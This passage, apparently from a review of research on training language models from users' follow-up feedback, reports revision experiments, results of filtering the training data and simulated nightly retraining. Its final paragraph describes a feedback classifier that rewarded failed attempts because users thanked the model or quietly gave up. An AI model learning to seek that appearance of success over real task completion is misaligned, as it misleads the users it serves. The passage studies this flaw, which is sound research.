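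Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless think that the automated judges in such tests make feedback look less useful than it is. They had two language models revise replies from real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a judge that couldn't see the feedback preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

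This could explain part of the loss on WildBench, but an automated judge also graded MT-Bench, where the feedback mostly helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions rather than training. On real conversations, their automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators.

The choice of conversations affects the results too. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who trained directly on follow-up messages, compared training on 14,000 conversations from a collection filtered for signs of feedback with training on 14,000 random ones. The filtered conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 15.5, while the random ones lowered it to 13.4. Both sets improved the model's general instruction following, but the filtered set improved it more.

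In most of these experiments, the models trained only once. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated deployments in which small Qwen3 models retrained every night on the attempts that seemed to have satisfied a simulated user. In an online shopping task, one classifier mistook polite users who had given up for satisfied ones, and three of its five deployments collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five deployments stayed close to the performance of a model that learned from the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of a model that judged its own work. In customer-service tasks, the classifier classified the users' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures because customers who couldn't see that the task had failed thanked the model.
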